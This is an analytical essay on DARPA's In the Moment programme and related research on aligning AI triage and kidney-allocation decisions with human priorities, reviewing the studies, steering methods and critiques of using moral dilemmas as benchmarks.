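In the first proper test, Cohn and colleagues showed decisions to 32 medics, nurses, doctors and paramedics, and alignment didn't significantly predict trust. The team blamed this on the small number of probes and on scenarios that left participants unsure how to apply their own priorities. For the next study, they added injury-severity scores and showed participants the options the decision-maker had rejected. Alignment then predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but not for "quality of life", the priority a medic gives to patients who are likely to recover good function.

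The team later re-scored the same data by comparing each person's answers with those of a larger reference group. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but the team developed it after the old one gave a weak result, so testing it on new participants would be fairer.

The programme's evaluation team has since run a study with different attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them probably combat medics, since 52 of the 75 recruits were. The study measured how much each person's priorities depended on:

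- whether a patient was to blame for the situation (merit focus);
- whether a patient belonged to the medic's own unit (affiliation focus);
- the medic's own safety; and
- finding more casualties instead of treating the current ones (search or stay).

Participants rated software set close to their own profile, software set far from it, and a baseline with no target. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once. These correlations are modest, as 0.22 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in ratings. But when participants had to choose, they preferred the aligned software to the baseline 85 per cent of the time. Both results can be true because a forced choice counts a slight preference the same as a strong one.

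The 85 per cent figure matches the programme's current target. Kitware, which builds some of the software, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that aligned systems outperformed baselines and earned higher trust ratings in Phase 1, which dealt with military triage. Phase 2 raised the target for choosing the aligned system from 60 to 85 per cent.

McVay and colleagues also found that people's answers to the probes predicted what they did in a more open virtual-reality emergency, including whom they treated first and whom they evacuated. A profile from a desk exercise would be of little use if medics acted differently under pressure, as drivers in simulators often do.

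British military medics took part in similar trials in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. ParaData, a website about Britain's airborne forces, names the unit as 16 Medical Regiment. Dstl, the British defence laboratory that worked with DARPA, says in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* that the trials covered merit, affiliation, and the quality and quantity of life. Researchers measured each medic's priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The medics reviewed the choices of a "lead medic" who either shared their priorities or didn't, and decided whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only after the exercise that the lead medic was an AI. Dstl announced the trials in March 2026 without giving results.

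Hiding the AI lets researchers measure the effect of shared priorities separately from people's feelings about machines. But a medic in the field would know that the decisions came from software, and those feelings would matter again. Some earlier studies found that people prefer humans for life-and-death decisions, while others found that people delegate more readily to a machine because it has no interests of its own. The blinded trials therefore can't show how many medics would let an AI make decisions about real casualties.

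Phase 2, which began in April 2025, also extends the work to cybersecurity. Defenders have to balance keeping data confidential, accurate and available. If an intruder gets into a hospital's network, for example, disconnecting the servers protects patients' records but stops doctors from reading them. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes software that predicts which of these priorities are relevant before it weighs them. Cybersecurity may be better than triage for checking the quality of decisions, because researchers can replay the same simulated attack and measure the damage.

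### Telling a language model what to value

Much of the programme's software relies on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Medical Triage Alignment dataset, 62 written scenarios for testing whether such models can follow six attributes.

| Attribute | Scenarios | What a high setting means |
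|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | 3 | Follow the rules, even if it seems to waste time |
| Fairness | 6 | Treat people the same, whatever their group, identity or past actions |
| Risk aversion | 8 | Prefer the option with less uncertain results |
| Continuing care | 12 | Keep treating current patients instead of switching to new ones |
| Moral desert | 12 | Favour patients who behaved well or didn't cause their own injury |
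| Utilitarianism | 21 | Save the most people, even by withholding care from those unlikely to benefit |

The simplest way to steer a model is to define the attribute in its instructions and describe how someone high or low on it behaves. Hu and colleagues improved on this by collecting five answers under the "high" instructions and five under the "low" ones, then treating the answers as votes. They scored each choice by counting its votes under the setting they wanted and subtracting its votes under the other.

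Suppose a model chooses patient A twice and patient B three times when given high-fairness instructions, but chooses B all five times when given low-fairness instructions. A majority vote over the high-fairness answers would select B. Subtracting the low-fairness counts from the high-fairness counts gives A a score of 2 − 0 = 2 and B a score of 3 − 5 = −2, so the software picks A. This corrects for the model's tendency to choose B regardless of its instructions.

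The subtraction can also turn a small difference in answers into opposite choices. If the high instructions produce A five times out of five and the low ones produce A four times out of five, the low setting still chooses B. With two options, the high and low settings always choose differently unless the votes tie. That suits a dataset in which each scenario has a high option and a low one, but in a real emergency it could make software reject a choice that nearly every medic would make.

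The table shows how often each model chose the option labelled as correct for the high setting and for the low setting.

| Model | No target (high / low) | Instructions only (high / low) | Instructions and vote (high / low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 60.6% / 39.4% | 58.3% / 38.6% | 46.5% / 48.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5% / 45.5% | 73.0% / 64.2% | 80.5% / 84.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.9% / 45.1% | 68.9% / 54.8% | 75.0% / 75.4% |
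| Llama 2 13B | 49.4% / 50.6% | 79.6% / 76.1% | 83.0% / 86.4% |

These are small models from 2023, and current ones are far more capable. The definition of "correct" matters more than the exact percentages. The researchers who wrote the scenarios labelled each option as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the label. An answer is correct if the chosen option's label matches the setting, whether or not the setting is a good one.

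*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for comparing differently steered models side by side. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are more serious. When given no target, the model chooses to treat the thief first because of those injuries. With moral desert set high, it chooses to treat the other person first because that person has more "moral merit". The second answer scores higher on the accuracy measure, although many doctors would call it a serious breach of medical ethics.

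Fairness and moral desert also conflict by definition, since fairness rules out considering a patient's past actions and moral desert requires it. Software set high on both has no consistent answer to the case of the thief. Developers can give one attribute more weight, but the medic's two scores don't determine which.

In Ravichandran and colleagues' tests, instructions raised the average accuracy of four newer models from about 50 per cent to between 66 and 75 per cent. A model with 70 billion parameters did no better than one with 7 billion. Kaleido, a model that estimates which values are relevant to a choice, reached 82.6 per cent overall but only 50 per cent on fairness, no better than guessing. There were so few scenarios that changing a couple of answers can shift these figures noticeably.

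The labels weren't always reliable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) revised the dataset and expanded it to 200 examples in *DecisionFlow*, partly because they found "frequent alignment errors" in the original. With their method, GPT-4o matched high targets 90.5 per cent of the time but low targets only 68.0 per cent. A low setting often means favouritism or a disregard for the rules, so models trained to behave well may be less likely to follow it. This could be reassuring, but it also means the software copies some people less accurately than others.

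In a later Kitware method, described in *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the language model rates each option on every attribute from 0 to 1, and a simple formula picks the option closest to the target. Suppose the target is 0.8 for merit and 0.3 for affiliation. Treating a soldier from the medic's own unit who caused the crash is rated 0.1 for merit and 0.9 for affiliation, while treating a civilian bystander is rated 0.9 and 0.1. The straight-line distances from the target are 0.92 for the soldier and 0.22 for the bystander, so the software chooses to treat the bystander.

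Anyone can inspect these ratings, which is an advantage over a model that outputs only a decision. But the calculation doesn't include the injuries, so if the soldier is bleeding to death and the bystander has a broken wrist, the distances stay the same unless the injuries affect the ratings. The software therefore needs a medical rule that takes priority over the profile.

### Learning a rule from many people

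Another approach is to learn a rule from the judgments of many people. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the combination of swaps that gives the most transplants, and several combinations can tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public judgments to break the ties.

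They first asked 100 people online to name features of patients that should or shouldn't count. Eighty thought age should count and ten thought it shouldn't, but the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Health habits such as drinking came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9).

Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and either had no other major illness or had skin cancer in remission. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness won 94.0 per cent of comparisons. The otherwise identical 70-year-old won 56.1 per cent, and the 30-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission won 43.5 per cent.

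Freedman and colleagues turned these choices into weights and tested them in simulations. The results depended almost entirely on the order in which the weights ranked the patients, not on their exact values. For patients with hard-to-match combinations of blood types, rank made a big difference to the chance of a transplant.

The weights never reduce the total number of transplants. If the algorithm can arrange either a three-way swap or a two-way swap that includes a higher-ranking patient, it always arranges the three-way swap. This limits the harm a bad preference can do, but doesn't make the preference fair to the patient who loses the tie.

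A single set of weights also hides disagreement. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), a follow-up, points out that many people's preferences differ greatly from the average. One person's answers can also vary. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked the same people the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers roughly 10 to 18 per cent of the time.

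Some of these changes may be mistakes, and others may be people changing their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) treats this distinction as a central problem for software that learns from human feedback. A designer should ignore a careless click and respect a considered change of mind, but the two look the same in the data. Asking people for their reasons would help, though it takes much longer than collecting clicks.

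A further difficulty is that people reach their decisions in different ways. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about their decisions on which patient should receive a kidney. Participants gave the same features different weights and used different methods, including rules of thumb to simplify the choice. For example, someone might compare the patients' ages first and consider drinking only if the ages are close. A formula that adds up points for age and drinking can't fully represent this, because a big enough difference in drinking would always outweigh the difference in age.

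Some systems save participants' time by using each answer to choose the most informative next question, but this doesn't remove the problem. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the method works well only if the designer's assumptions about people's preferences are suitable and the answers don't vary too much.

### Can dilemmas test whether software is ethical?

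Researchers also give dilemmas to language models that nobody has steered. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), Kazuhiro Takemoto gave Moral Machine dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models' choices broadly matched people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, although those of PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people's in other ways. The models' choices also tended to be more rigid than people's.

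Language models also seem to rarely express doubt about who should receive a kidney. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared models with human participants and found that extra training on human answers made the models agree with people more and express indecision more often. Even after this training, the models were often undecided in the wrong cases.

Travis LaCroix makes a more fundamental objection in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a way to score performance on it. If a program labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, the benchmark can mark it wrong because there is a fact about what the photograph shows. A benchmark built on the Moral Machine can only measure how closely a program matches the survey responses. LaCroix argues that researchers who call this match ethical performance use survey data as a stand-in for moral facts.

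LaCroix also thinks people who use dilemmas this way misunderstand their purpose. Foot invented the runaway tram to test a moral principle, and the case is useful because people can argue about what explains their verdict. Scoring software on whether it gives the popular verdict leaves out that argument.

This objection is convincing against anyone who reads a high score as proof of good ethics. It is weaker against the triage dataset, whose labels only identify which option goes with which attribute. A score of 84 per cent on that dataset shows that people can steer the software, which is worth knowing. But Hu and colleagues invite readers to see such a score as proof of good ethics when they describe language models as "ethical decision-makers".

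Dilemmas can also reveal faults even when the right answer is unknown. If swapping only the race of two patients changes the program's choice, the program has a problem whichever patient should have come first.

### Does a decision-maker like me decide well?

In the Moment's main test measures whether medics trust software that shares their priorities. Their trust would not show that the software makes good decisions, because people can trust someone who shares their mistakes.

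A pilot study from the programme illustrates the danger that people will trust a decision-maker for agreeing with them, even when they cannot judge whether its choices are medically sound. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave triage scenarios to 263 people with no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when a simulated decision-maker made the same kind of choice as the participant. The effect was fairly weak, with correlations of 0.15 among participants from Reddit and 0.22 among those from a paid survey site.

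Medical training should help people notice clinical errors, but it doesn't remove every bias. A medic might treat soldiers from their own unit before strangers with worse injuries. Software that did the same would score high on alignment with the medic, who would probably trust it more. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded soldier before another. The strangers would have good reason to object to waiting, but nobody asks them to rate the software.

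*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that whether to delegate to an agent should depend on how closely it shares your values, how accurate its beliefs are, and what actions are open to it. A medic may therefore do better with a program that shares their priorities less closely but judges injuries more accurately. Suppose one program has exactly the medic's priorities but misjudges the injuries in 30 per cent of cases, while another differs from those priorities in 10 per cent of cases and misjudges the injuries in 5 per cent. If these problems are independent, the second program makes the choice the medic would want, for the right reasons, in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent for the first.

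DARPA reasons that because experts disagree, there may be no agreed answer to score the software against, but researchers can at least compare it with people whom others already trust. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as the willingness to delegate a difficult decision, and gives the goal as "appropriate trust" rather than as much trust as possible. DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) similarly describes the aim as AI that people can trust "and not be foolish to do so".

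The programme also treats alignment as an addition to competence, which McVay and colleagues summarize as "AI beyond competence, aligned to expert decision makers". It has advisers on law and ethics. According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Turek expected the research to support some systems that people can override as well as fully automated ones.

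This is a good reply for choices like search or stay. Two excellent medics can reasonably differ about whether to look for more casualties, and a medic who has to hand over the decision benefits from software that does what they expect. The reply is much weaker for merit and affiliation. When experts disagree about whether to treat the thief first, some of them may be wrong, so the range of their answers doesn't show which answers are acceptable.

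The appeal to competence also needs separate evidence. Researchers could show medics one program that shares their priorities but makes clinical errors, and another that has different priorities but makes none. If medics preferred the first, their trust would be a poor guide to which program to use. The injury-severity scores that Cohn and colleagues added to their scenarios could help estimate how many patients would survive under each program.

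A safer design would use a profile only to choose among options that are already acceptable on other grounds, as Freedman and colleagues did with public judgments. Law and medical need would first rule out passing over a dying thief or a badly wounded stranger. The system could then use a medic's profile to decide whether to search or stay, or which of two equally urgent patients to treat first, as long as the choice didn't depend on either patient's unit or past.

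McVay and colleagues also suggest software that would advocate for patients, taking account of how they live and what they want from treatment. Deciding as a particular person would is a much better standard for this software than for software based on a medic's profile, which determines what happens to someone else. Patients are entitled to decide how much risk to accept for a better quality of life, and software that decides as they would follows their choice about their own body.
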